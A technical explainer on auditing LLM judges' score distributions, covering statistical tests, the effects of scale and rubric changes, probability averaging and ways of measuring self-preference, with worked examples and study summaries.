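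Across models and datasets, higher kurtosis went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.60 on each task. Sato and colleagues suggest that developers without human ratings could use kurtosis to choose between judges. That seems risky, because a judge that gives half the answers a 3 and half a 4 has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. By this measure, it looks less bunched than judge F, which uses all five scores equally. Kurtosis is also undefined for a judge that gives every answer the same score, because the variance is zero.

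Kurtosis describes a whole set of scores, so it can't show which answers a judge tends to give its most common score. Sato and colleagues measured this with the mode ratio, the share of a judge's ten scores for one answer that match its most common score overall. On English-to-German translation, three of the four judges had a higher mode ratio when the text was more predictable to a language model, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.31 in absolute value. They read this as stronger bias on fluent sentences, but fluent translations may also deserve an 8 more often.

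### Chi-square and the even spread

A chi-square test can check whether a judge uses every score equally often. With 100 answers and five scores, an even spread would put 20 answers at each score, and the statistic is

chi-square = Σ (count − 20)² / 20

For the people in the example, the statistic is (100 + 0 + 400 + 0 + 100) / 20 = 30. If a judge picked each score at random with equal probability, the statistic would exceed 9.49 only about 5% of the time. Judge P fails the test with 127.5, and judge F passes with 0. The people also fail, because forty of the answers deserved a 3. An even spread is the right standard only if someone chose the answers so that their quality was evenly spread.

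The result also depends heavily on the number of answers. If people scored 30 answers in the same proportions, the statistic would be 9.0 and their scores would pass. With 1,000 answers, it would be 300. The test measures how strong the evidence of unevenness is, not how uneven the scores are.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) studied the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). An even spread of scores was the right standard here because the researchers picked 100 drawings at each score, except for 0, where they had only 97.

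GPT-5 scored 92% of these drawings within one point of the reference score, about the same as the best image model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the task (91%). The errors clustered at the ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a reference score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100.

Some of this compression would happen with any imperfect judge, because an incorrect score for a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be too high. Mistakes in the reference scores add to the effect, since some drawings labelled 0 will deserve a 1. Both problems also affect the trained image model, so it is a useful comparison. It erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The slope of GPT-5's scores against the reference scores was 0.049 lower than the image model's (95%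 confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 therefore compressed the scale more than the image model, but the difference in slope was small.

Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could recognise extreme drawings but tended to avoid extreme scores. They point out that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved only a 4. Their figures support this argument at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only 2% of those that deserved a 1. It could evidently tell these drawings apart, but its threshold for giving a 0 was strict. At the top, however, it gave a 5 to 22% of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26% of those that deserved a 4, which looks more like a failure to tell the two groups apart. Adjusting the scores afterwards can correct a threshold that is too strict, but it can't separate drawings that the judge can't tell apart.

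An auditor can also make an even spread correct by asking for relative ratings. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies, giving a 1 to the worst fifth, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. Each score should have gone to 20% of them. When the model rated one executive at a time, it gave these shares:

| Fifth | Correct share | GPT-5-mini's share |
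|---|---|---|
| Worst (1) | 20% | 0.2% |
| Second worst (2) | 20% | 3.4% |
| Middle (3) | 20% | 49.3% |
| Second best (4) | 20% | 33.6% |
| Best (5) | 20% | 13.5% |

Bunching in the middle can be a sensible response to uncertainty. A rater who knows little about an executive will make smaller errors on average by guessing 3 than by guessing 1 or 5. But uncertainty alone would not explain why 47% of executives were rated above the middle fifth and under 4% below it.

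The same model used the bottom of the scale when it had better information. In another experiment, Rilke and Sliwka asked it to rate workers who had typed out text from hard-to-read images. It saw how many images each worker got right on one of ten pages, along with the average and standard deviation for all workers. It put 22.3% of the workers in the bottom fifth, and the shares for the other fifths ranged from 15.8% to 22.3%. An auditor therefore can't use the judge's scores for the executives to predict how it will spread its scores on another task.

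### Distance from the human distribution

For most sets of answers, the human scores are a better standard than an even spread. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change per answer, in points, that would turn the judge's distribution into the human one. On a 1–5 scale it is

distance = |H₁ − J₁| + |H₂ − J₂| + |H₃ − J₃| + |H₄ − J₄|

where H_k is the share of answers that people scored k or lower, and J_k is the same share for the judge. In the example, these shares are 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90 for people and 0, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.95 for judge P. The differences are 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.05, which add up to 0.75. For judge F each difference is 0.10, so the distance is 0.40.

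The distance takes the order of the scores into account, so changing a 3 to a 5 counts twice as much as changing it to a 4. It reflects both the average score and the shape of the distribution. Judge P's average is 0.65 points above the human average, which accounts for most of its distance. Judge F's average matches the human average, so a severity check would not detect a difference. All of its distance comes from giving too many extreme scores.

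*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this distance to estimates of quality derived from the scores. It uses the distance rather than correlation, which ignores the shape of the distribution, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common way of comparing distributions. In the example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Judge P's distribution from the human one is infinite because P never gives a 1 and people do. It would still be infinite if people had given a 1 to only one answer in a thousand.

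The auditor needs a baseline to interpret the distance between two score distributions. One option is to split the human raters into two groups and measure the distance between them. A judge that is no further from people than people are from each other has little to fix in its distribution. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* had no human reference, so it used the distance between two judges that ran on providers' servers, which averaged 0.090. One local model, Qwen3.8-27B, was about as far from one of those judges as they were from each other. This is evidence that the local model judged similarly, but all three judges could have been too lenient.

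A judge's single-call scores should also be compared with individual human ratings rather than averages, because averaging several raters' scores narrows the distribution. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.37, as in the ratings of spoken English that Uehara analysed, averaging ten raters reduces the standard deviation by about a third. The judge's scores might then look too spread out beside the human averages, even if they were no more spread out than a single rater's scores.

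The human distribution can be wrong too. Rilke and Sliwka collected staff ratings from earlier studies of companies that used five-point scales. In one study, managers put 82% of employees in the top two categories and under 1% in the bottom two. In another, 81% of employees got the middle score. A judge that matched either distribution might just be copying the managers' lenience or their reluctance to give high or low scores.

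### A perfect histogram with no information

Suppose a program shuffles the 100 human scores in the example and assigns them to the answers at random. Its histogram is identical to the human one, so its entropy (2.12 bits) and kurtosis (−0.50) are the same too, and its distance from the human distribution is zero. But its scores don't depend on what the answers contain, and their expected correlation with the human scores is zero.

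Some measures of agreement would still make the program seem fairly accurate. On average, it would match the human score on 26% of answers and come within one point on 66%, with an average error of 1.2 points. The Wasserstein distance is only a lower limit on this average error. Judge P, at a distance of 0.75, must be wrong by at least 0.75 points per answer on average, but a distance of zero doesn't guarantee that a judge scores individual answers accurately.

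Rilke and Sliwka found a less extreme version of this in another experiment. They had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five levels of quality, chosen at random with equal probability, and had a separate copy of the model rate them. With general labels such as "Meets Expectations", the ratings were too high and the bottom scores were rare. Asking for fifths instead brought the distribution much closer to an even spread, which was correct here. But the ratings were hardly any more accurate. The average gap between the rating and the intended quality fell by only about 0.01 points, which was within the margin of error.

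Conversely, a judge with a poor histogram can rank answers well. Judge P could have given a 2 to the five answers that people ranked lowest, a 3 to the next 30, a 4 to the next 60 and a 5 to the top five. It would then have tied many answers but never scored a worse one above a better one.

### Testing a difference on the same answers

The standard chi-square test for comparing two groups can't reliably show whether a gap between the judge's and the people's score distributions could be due to chance. It assumes that the groups are independent, but the judge and the people scored the same answers.

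Suppose a third judge, M, agrees with people on 90 of the 100 answers and gives a 4 to the ten others, which people gave a 3. Its counts are 10, 20, 30, 30 and 10. The test for independent groups adds up (difference in counts)² / (sum of counts) over the five scores, which comes to 100/70 + 100/50 = 3.43. This is well below the threshold of 9.49, so the auditor would conclude there was no evidence of a difference.

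The test misses the pattern because it allows for the possibility that M scored a better batch of answers than the people did, when both scored the same batch. M gave the higher score on all ten answers where the scores differed. If M and the people were equally likely to give the higher score, all ten differences would go the same way only 2 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.2% of the time.

The Stuart–Maxwell test uses this pairing. DescTools' *Stuart-Maxwell Marginal Homogeneity Test*, the manual page for a function in the statistical software R, describes it as a test for two raters who sort the same objects into k categories. The auditor starts with a table of n_jk, the number of answers that people scored j and the judge scored k. The statistic is then

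statistic = dᵀ S⁻¹ d

Here d lists, for each score, the judge's count minus the people's count. S contains the variances and covariances expected if the two distributions are really the same. Its diagonal entry for score k is the number of answers to which either the judge or the people gave a k, but not both. Its entry for two different scores j and k is −(n_jk + n_kj). The auditor leaves out one score, because the counts must add up to 100 and so the last one follows from the others. With five scores, the threshold is again 9.49.

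Answers on which the judge and the people agree drop out of the calculation. When only two scores are involved, as with judge M, the formula simplifies to

(moves up − moves down)² / (moves up + moves down) = (10 − 0)² / (10 + 0) = 10

This special case is McNemar's test. Its 5% threshold is 3.84, so the paired test detects the difference easily.

The Stuart–Maxwell test has a weakness on rating scales. As *Extending the Stuart-Maxwell Test to Account for Ordinal Category Levels* (2021) points out, it treats the scores as unordered labels, so a move from 1 to 5 counts no more than a move from 3 to 4. PSI AIMS's *Marginal Homogeneity Tests*, a guide with code, includes a version for ordered scores. If the auditor uses the scores themselves as the values, that version amounts to

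Z = sum of differences / √(sum of squared differences)

where each difference is the judge's score minus the people's score for one answer. For judge M, Z is 10 / √10 = 3.16, beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. But this version only compares averages. Judge F and the people both average 3.00, so its Z is exactly zero, however different their histograms are.

A permutation test avoids both problems, because the auditor can choose which statistic to test. To test the Wasserstein distance, the auditor gives each answer a 50% chance of having its judge score and human score swapped, then recalculates the distance between the two sets of scores. The auditor repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the distance is at least as large as the distance between the original scores.

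For judge M the real distance is 0.10. Swapping equal scores changes nothing, so only the ten disagreements matter, and the distance reaches 0.10 only if all ten 4s end up on the same side. That happens in 2 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, the same 0.2% as before. The auditor can use the same procedure for entropy or the share of top scores, or to compare two judges. If several answers share a question, one coin toss should decide the swap for all of them.

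## Finding out whether the scale or the prompt shapes the distribution

A judge may give most answers a 4 because they deserve a 4, or because something about the scale or the prompt makes it favour that number. To find out which, the auditor can change one feature of the scale or prompt and have the same judge score the same answers again. If the scores depend only on quality, they should barely change.

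### Changing one feature at a time

Scores on different scales need a common range before the auditor can compare them. The usual formula converts them to a scale from 0 to 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A 4 on a 0–5 scale and an 8 on a 0–10 scale both become 80 when converted to a 0–100 range. Scales that start at 1 don't match as closely. A 4 on a 1–5 scale becomes 75 and an 8 on a 1–10 scale becomes 77.8, so a judge could seem slightly more generous on the 1–10 scale when it isn't.

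Rounding also moves scores. If an answer deserves a 70, a judge that uses only whole numbers on a 0–5 scale has to give it the equivalent of 60 or 80, so it makes sense to count only the scores that move by more than 10 points.

The auditor should also run the original version twice to see how much the score distribution varies when nothing has changed. Only a larger shift is evidence that the scale or prompt matters. The permutation test for comparing a judge with people can also be used to compare the two versions of the scale.

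### End points and width

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), GPT-5-mini scored the same 2,284 answers on 13 scales. It had also written the answers, in response to questions from six benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat. The prompt asked for a number between a minimum and a maximum, without describing what any score meant.

Some unusual ranges lowered the scores. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the average rescaled score was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100, and 88.3 on 0.3–0.7. Across the 12 alternatives to the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

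Kim and colleagues then varied the end points and the width separately, this time using the 0–100 scale for comparison:

| Range | Most common score | Rescaled | Scores that moved more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 7.0 | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3 to 4 | 4.0 | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 100 | 12.1% |
| 0.74 to 15.74 | 15.74 | 100 | 9.6% |

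On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, as if 7 were the top score. A 7.0 is a fifth of the range below the top, so those answers lost 20 points when rescaled to 0–100. The result for the scale from 3.7 to 4.7 is less clear, because a 4.6 becomes exactly 90, the threshold for a top answer. Odd end points did no harm when the nearest round number was very close to the top. On the scale from 1.3 to 2.04, for example, a 2.00 still becomes 95.

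The width of the scale mattered much less. Raising the top of a 0.74 to 1.48 scale to 15.74 reduced the share of scores that moved, from 16.0% to 9.6%.

Few developers would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but testing one can reveal a judge's scoring habits. Some judges have much stronger habits than GPT-5-mini. Kim and colleagues had 17 models score answers to science and mathematics questions on scales of 0–5 and 0.74–1.48. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. It was 88.0% for Gemma 3 4B, yet that model scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 87.5% of the time (counting a tie as half). A judge can therefore be good at telling correct answers from wrong ones even when its scores depend heavily on the scale.

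The language of the instructions can also matter. With Korean instead of English instructions, the share of GPT-5-mini's coding scores that moved between these two scales rose from 19.4% to 47.4%. An auditor should repeat the check in every language the judge's instructions will use.

None of this necessarily affects rankings. When GPT-5-mini scored eight models on six of the scales, the order of the models never changed, although two of the scales lowered the average on Arena-Hard by more than 9 points. The choice of scale matters more when there is a pass mark or when someone compares scores from studies that used different scales.

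### Reversing the scale

Another test keeps the numbers but reverses their meaning, so that 1 is excellent and 5 is very poor. The auditor converts each reversed score back by subtracting it from 6. Suppose a judge gives most answers a 4 on the normal scale. If it does so because the answers are good, it should give most of them a 2 on the reversed scale, which converts back to 4. If it favours the number 4 itself, it will keep giving mostly 4s, which convert to 2.

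An overlapping team, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran this test in November 2026 with seven judges and five benchmarks. Each judge scored the answers twice on the normal scale and once on the reversed scale. These are some of the results for SummEval, a set of news summaries:

| Judge | Same score in two normal runs | Same score in normal and reversed runs | Gap in percentage points |
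|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4 |

The reversal caused nearly all of Gemma 4's changes, but most of GPT-5.4's would have happened anyway. Without the second normal run, the two models would look equally sensitive to reversal.

The gap was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 25 of them, it was more than 2 points and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a larger gap than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks, so bigger models did not always have smaller gaps.

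The criterion being judged also seemed to matter. On SummEval, reversal affected six of the seven judges least when they checked whether a summary agreed with its source, and most when they rated coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they have something concrete to check against. They note an exception on another benchmark, where safety was among the most affected criteria even though its rules were fairly explicit.

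A gap shows that the numbers influence the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores on the normal scale are wrong. Low numbers usually mean bad marks, so a judge could make more mistakes on an unfamiliar reversed scale. Kim and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o mini by also repeating the reversed run. The model gave the same score 86.6% of the time when the reversed scale was repeated, 90.2% when the normal scale was repeated, and 65.0% between the two scales. The reversed scale was a little noisier, but noise explains only a small part of the gap.

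*Same Judgment, Different Scores* did not include repeat runs. If GPT-5-mini changes about a fifth of its SummEval scores when nothing has changed, much of the paper's 14.2% average movement between scales could be noise. The two studies used different prompts and answers, so it's hard to say how much. But the 81.5% for the scale from 6.2 to 7.2 is far too large for noise to explain.

One possible remedy is to average the normal score and the converted reversed score. This improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, though usually by a small amount. On SummEval, for example, Gemma's rank correlation with people rose from 0.394 to 0.408. But averaging any two runs reduces noise, so the fair comparison is with the average of two normal runs or two reversed runs. Across 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, mixing directions never clearly beat both. A developer who can make two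 calls per answer may gain as much by repeating the same prompt.

### Comparing 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

An LLM judge's scores can depend on the scale even if no scale is better than the others. Finding the best scale requires comparing the judge's scores with human scores on each one.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks covering topics such as sentence similarity, toxic language and the quality of chat answers. Everyone could use fractions on every scale, so the 0–5 scale was no coarser than the others. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls when one set is consistently higher.

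| Scale | Agreement between judges and people | Reliability of the people's average | Reliability of the judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall and 0–10 the worst. The evidence is fairly weak, because they used only 25 items per benchmark and report no confidence intervals for these figures. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–10 for chat answers from MT-Bench and 0–100 for sentence similarity.

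The 0–10 scale may also have been harder for the human raters to use consistently than for the LLM judges. The judges' average was most reliable on that scale, while the reliability of the six male raters' average fell to 0.836, from about 0.90 on the other two scales. The six female raters showed no such drop. With so few raters, one or two people who used the 0–10 scale differently could account for much of the result.

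Li and colleagues also used the full benchmarks to measure how closely each judge's scores agreed across the three scales. Agreement averaged 0.958 for moral dilemmas but 0.740 for MT-Bench, where it ranged from 0.479 for Mistral 7B to 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of that disagreement is random, because the judges ran with a randomness setting of 1. Even so, a scale that works for one task may not be safe to reuse for a more subjective one.

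### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

A rubric is the part of the prompt that describes each score. An auditor can list its levels from 5 down to 1 without changing what any number means, or replace the numbers with letters. Neither change should affect a judge that follows the descriptions.

A different team, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying such changes after a problem with a financial advice assistant. Adding one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt had shifted its scores for unrelated answers. They went on to test five judges, starting from a prompt that listed scores from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human ratings:

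| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| List the scores from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| List the scores in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Use letter grades | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Use Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Add a reference answer marked as a 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

The study did not repeat the original prompt, so these figures include an unknown amount of ordinary noise. They are also a poor guide to accuracy. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 changed almost half of Qwen3 8B's scores, yet its rank correlation with people's scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522.

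Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as a descending rubric or letter grades, but advise against random order because it tends to reduce accuracy. Descending order raised the correlation with human ratings for all five judges on BiGGen Bench, but lowered it for two of them on FLASK, the other human-rated benchmark. Despite the advice against it, random order gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on BiGGen Bench among these formats, at 0.595 compared with 0.567 for the original prompt. No single format seems best for every judge, so a developer would have to test a few on human-rated answers.

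The reference answer had the largest effect on GPT-4o, and that effect was probably useful. Judges generally agreed with people more when they were given a reference answer marked as a 5 than when they had no reference or one marked lower. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 judges tended to give other answers a similar score. A developer who adds one mediocre example to show the judge what a 3 looks like may therefore get too many 3s.

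The 45.5% doesn't show how much of this comes from the score attached to the reference answer, because the original prompt had no reference answer. An auditor can separate the effect of the answer from the effect of its score by adding the same reference answer with and without the score. Changing the score while keeping the text the same would isolate the effect of the number.

### Choosing another score range

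If a judge overuses an 8 on a 0–9 scale, an obvious remedy is a different range. Sato and colleagues tried this with the four aligned models from their translation and grammar tests. The table gives the excess kurtosis of each judge's scores (higher means more bunching), followed by the correlation with human scores:

| Task and judge | 1–5 | 0–9 | 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Gemma 7B | 71.8; 0.05 | 128.2; 0.08 | 87.5; 0.14 |
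| Translation, Mistral 7B | 12.0; 0.22 | 52.9; 0.20 | 42.0; 0.21 |
| Translation, Llama 3 8B | 10.2; 0.27 | 21.1; 0.35 | 24.0; 0.33 |
| Translation, Qwen2 7B | 6.9; 0.34 | 4.2; 0.38 | 5.3; 0.37 |
| Grammar, Gemma 7B | −0.6; 0.45 | 1.0; 0.43 | 5.4; 0.44 |
| Grammar, Mistral 7B | 2.0; 0.33 | 8.5; 0.25 | 12.1; 0.33 |
| Grammar, Llama 3 8B | 0.7; 0.25 | 3.5; 0.18 | 2.2; 0.18 |
| Grammar, Qwen2 7B | 2.1; 0.35 | 2.2; 0.37 | 4.6; 0.30 |

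Widening the range from 0–9 to 1–100 reduced the bunching of scores in only three of the eight cases. The correlation with human ratings rose in four cases, fell in three and stayed the same in one.

Narrowing the range to 1–5 reduced bunching more reliably, in seven of the eight cases, but it didn't always make the scores more accurate. On translation, three of the four judges agreed with people less on the 1–5 scale than on 0–9, while on grammar three of the four agreed more.

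Sato and colleagues still consider changing the score range the most promising remedy they tried, but they warn that the best range depends on the model and the task. Their alternatives often spread the scores without improving them. Raising the randomness setting reduced bunching, but raising it too far made the scores less accurate. Reweighting the scores using the distribution of human scores cut Mistral's kurtosis on translation from 52.9 to 3.4, but its correlation with human scores fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

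### Describing what the scores mean

Since GPT-5-mini often gave a 7.0 on a scale that ended at 7.2, *Same Judgment, Different Scores* also tested two clearer prompts. One listed every permitted score (6.2, 6.3 and so on). The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and something in between to a partly correct one. The table shows how many scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale were still more than 10 points away from those on the 0–5 scale:

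| Benchmark | Original prompt | List of permitted scores | Description of both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Describing the ends of the scale almost solved the problem for mathematics but helped much less with chat answers, probably because a mathematics solution can be fully correct, whereas it is harder to say when a chat answer is perfect. Without human ratings, it's also unclear whether the scores became more accurate. GPT-5-mini gave its own Arena-Hard answers an average of 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, which may well have been too generous, so moving closer to those scores isn't necessarily an improvement.

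Describing every level doesn't remove the influence of the numbers either. BiGGen Bench gives each question its own description of every score from 1 to 5. When *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the benchmark's scale, GPT-4o mini's gap was still 24 percentage points, about the same as on SummEval, where the prompt described only the lowest and highest scores.

### Averaging the judge's probabilities

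A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the judge is about to write a score, it therefore has a probability for each score on the scale. Developers usually keep only the score it writes, which is the most likely one if the randomness setting is zero. They could instead use the average:

average score = Σ k × p_k

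where p_k is the probability of score k, after dividing by the total probability of all the valid scores. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two answers:

| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The most likely score for both answers is 5, so they tie. The averages are different:

A: 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 4.4

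B: 5 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 4.0

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods using four judges and two benchmarks made of pairs of answers in which the better one is known. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without explaining its reasoning, using the average raised its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%.

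Almost all of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the study counted each tie as half right. The average was higher for the better answer in 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points.

Making the scale finer, from 9 to 99 possible scores, raised the share of ties in GPT-4o's most likely scores from 17% to 20% and lowered accuracy to 81.7%. The judge probably still gave the same few scores most of the time.

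The average is less useful when the judge explains its reasoning before giving a score, because the explanation usually leaves most of the probability on one number. Adding an explanation reduced the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities from 10% of the scale's range to 4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with the average from 79.3% to 72.7%. But leaving out the explanation can also lower accuracy. When the small judge Prometheus 2 7B had to choose directly between two answers on MT-Bench, its accuracy was 75.4% with an explanation and 33.4% without one.

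If a provider doesn't reveal a model's probabilities, the developer can call the judge several times with some randomness and average the scores, as Sato and colleagues did.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) asks the judge for a score on a finer, 100-point scale, averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original range. The paper tests how often a judge's scores conflict with its own pairwise comparisons, for example when the answer with the lower score wins. For Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. G-Eval, a simpler form of probability averaging, reduced them to 15.8%, so the additional steps made little difference.

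Part of this reduction is almost automatic, because Wang and colleagues count it as a conflict when two answers have the same score but one wins the comparison. Breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts without improving the judge. Their accuracy results are therefore more reassuring. On the 100-point scale, TrustJudge's scores were closer to the human-checked scores than ordinary scores were in 52% to 56% of cases, depending on the judge.

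The method left the rate of conflicts on mathematics questions almost unchanged across three small judges, at 19.6% compared with 19.4% for ordinary scores. It reduced conflicts from 58.8% to 49.3% for a small reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B, but that was still about twice the rate for the ordinary Llama model.

Anyone who uses TrustJudge should also check the conversion. The published formula multiplies the average by the ratio of the two ranges, which works only if both scales start at 0. On scales that start at 1, it would turn a perfect 100 into 4.04 instead of 5. The correct version subtracts the old minimum first and adds the new one at the end:

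converted score = new minimum + (average − old minimum) × (new range / old range)

Averaging also makes the histogram harder to interpret. If a judge gives an answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, averaging changes the answer's score from 5 to 4.6. The share of top scores can then drop to nearly zero, and a ceiling effect can seem to disappear, even though the judge is almost as lenient as before.

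## Measuring whether a judge favours its own answers

A judge that gives its own answers high scores may be favouring itself, but it may also have written good answers or be lenient with everyone. The simplest measures of self-preference do not separate these explanations, as an invented example shows.

### Three judges that score each other

Models A, B and C answer the same questions, and each one then scores all the answers from 0 to 10. These are the average scores, with the human averages for comparison:

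| | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Judge A | 7.6 | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Judge C | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Judge A scores every answer one point too high and adds another 0.6 points to its own. Judge B always agrees with people, and judge C scores every answer one point too low. A good measure should therefore give 0.6 for A and zero for B and C. Three obvious measures give these results:

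| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with rivals: score for its own answers minus its average score for the others' | +0.6 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Comparison with outside judges: score for its own answers minus the other judges' average for the same answers | +2.1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Comparison with people: gap from the human average on its own answers minus its average gap on the others' | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |

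The comparison with rivals measures differences in quality as well as bias. Judge B gives its own answers a 7 and the others an average of 5.5, but its answers are in fact 1.5 points better. Judge C seems hard on itself because it wrote the worst answers. The figure for A is correct only because A's answers are exactly as good as the average of the other two.

Psychologists have the same problem when people rate themselves and each other. *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias* found that people who rated themselves higher than they rated others seemed better adjusted, but the link disappeared after controlling for how highly others rated them.

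The comparison with outside judges controls for answer quality, because all the judges score the same answers, but it doesn't control for severity. Judge A is one point too lenient, and judges B and C are half a point too harsh on average. This 1.5-point difference adds to A's real self-preference of 0.6, so the comparison gives 2.1.

Comparing the judge's scores with human scores removes both. Judge A scores its own answers 1.6 points above the human average and other answers 1 point above it, so it favours its own answers by 0.6 points.

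The measures give different results for individual judges, but every row of the table averages 0.2, which is A's 0.6 points divided among three judges. The averages match because the effects of quality and severity cancel out across the panel when every judge is also an author and scores everyone. The two simpler comparisons can therefore show whether a panel favours its own answers on average, but not which judges do.

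Awuni and colleagues found this in their own panel when they measured each judge's support for models from its own family. When they compared that support with the judge's support for rival models, the Qwen judge seemed strongly biased (+16.0 percentage points) and the Yi judge not at all (−0.4), mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When they compared it with outside judges' support for the same models, both judges came out at +7.6. The average across all four families was about 6.7 either way. Comparing with outside judges worked here because the judges were picking winners, so each gave the same number of wins and none could be more lenient than another.

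### Doing without human ratings

An auditor can also recover judge A's 0.6 points without human ratings, by setting aside the scores that judges gave themselves. The auditor can use the other six scores to work out how lenient each judge is and how good each author is, and then predict what judge A would give its own answers if it didn't favour them.

Judge A scored C's answers one point higher than judge B did. B gave A's answers a 6, so A should give them a 7. Judge C's scores lead to the same prediction, because A scored B's answers two points higher than C did, and C gave A's answers a 5. A actually gave its own answers a 7.6, which is 0.6 higher than predicted. The same steps predict a 7 for B's own answers and a 4 for C's, which are exactly the scores B and C gave themselves.

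With real scores the two routes will differ a little, and a least-squares fit averages them. For n judges that all score each other, the fit gives

predicted own score = [(n − 1) × (given + received) − n × overall] / (n − 2)

where "given" is the average score the judge gives the other authors, "received" is the average score its answers get from the other judges, and "overall" is the average of all the scores between different models. For judge A this is [2 × (7 + 5.5) − 3 × 6] / 1 = 7.

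The psychologist David Kenny describes the same approach for people, based on work from 2004. It adjusts a person's rating of themselves for how highly they rate people in general and how highly other people rate them.

The method assumes that no judge favours or marks down any other author. Suppose judge B adds 0.6 points to A's answers, perhaps because the same company made both models. The predictions for A, B and C then become 7.3, 7.3 and 3.7. Judge A seems to favour itself by only 0.3 points, judge B seems to mark itself down by 0.3, and judge C seems to favour itself by 0.3.

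The two ways of calculating A's score now give different results, 7.6 and 7.0, which is a warning sign. But with three judges this is the only check available, and it doesn't show which score is wrong. Eight judges would provide 41 checks.

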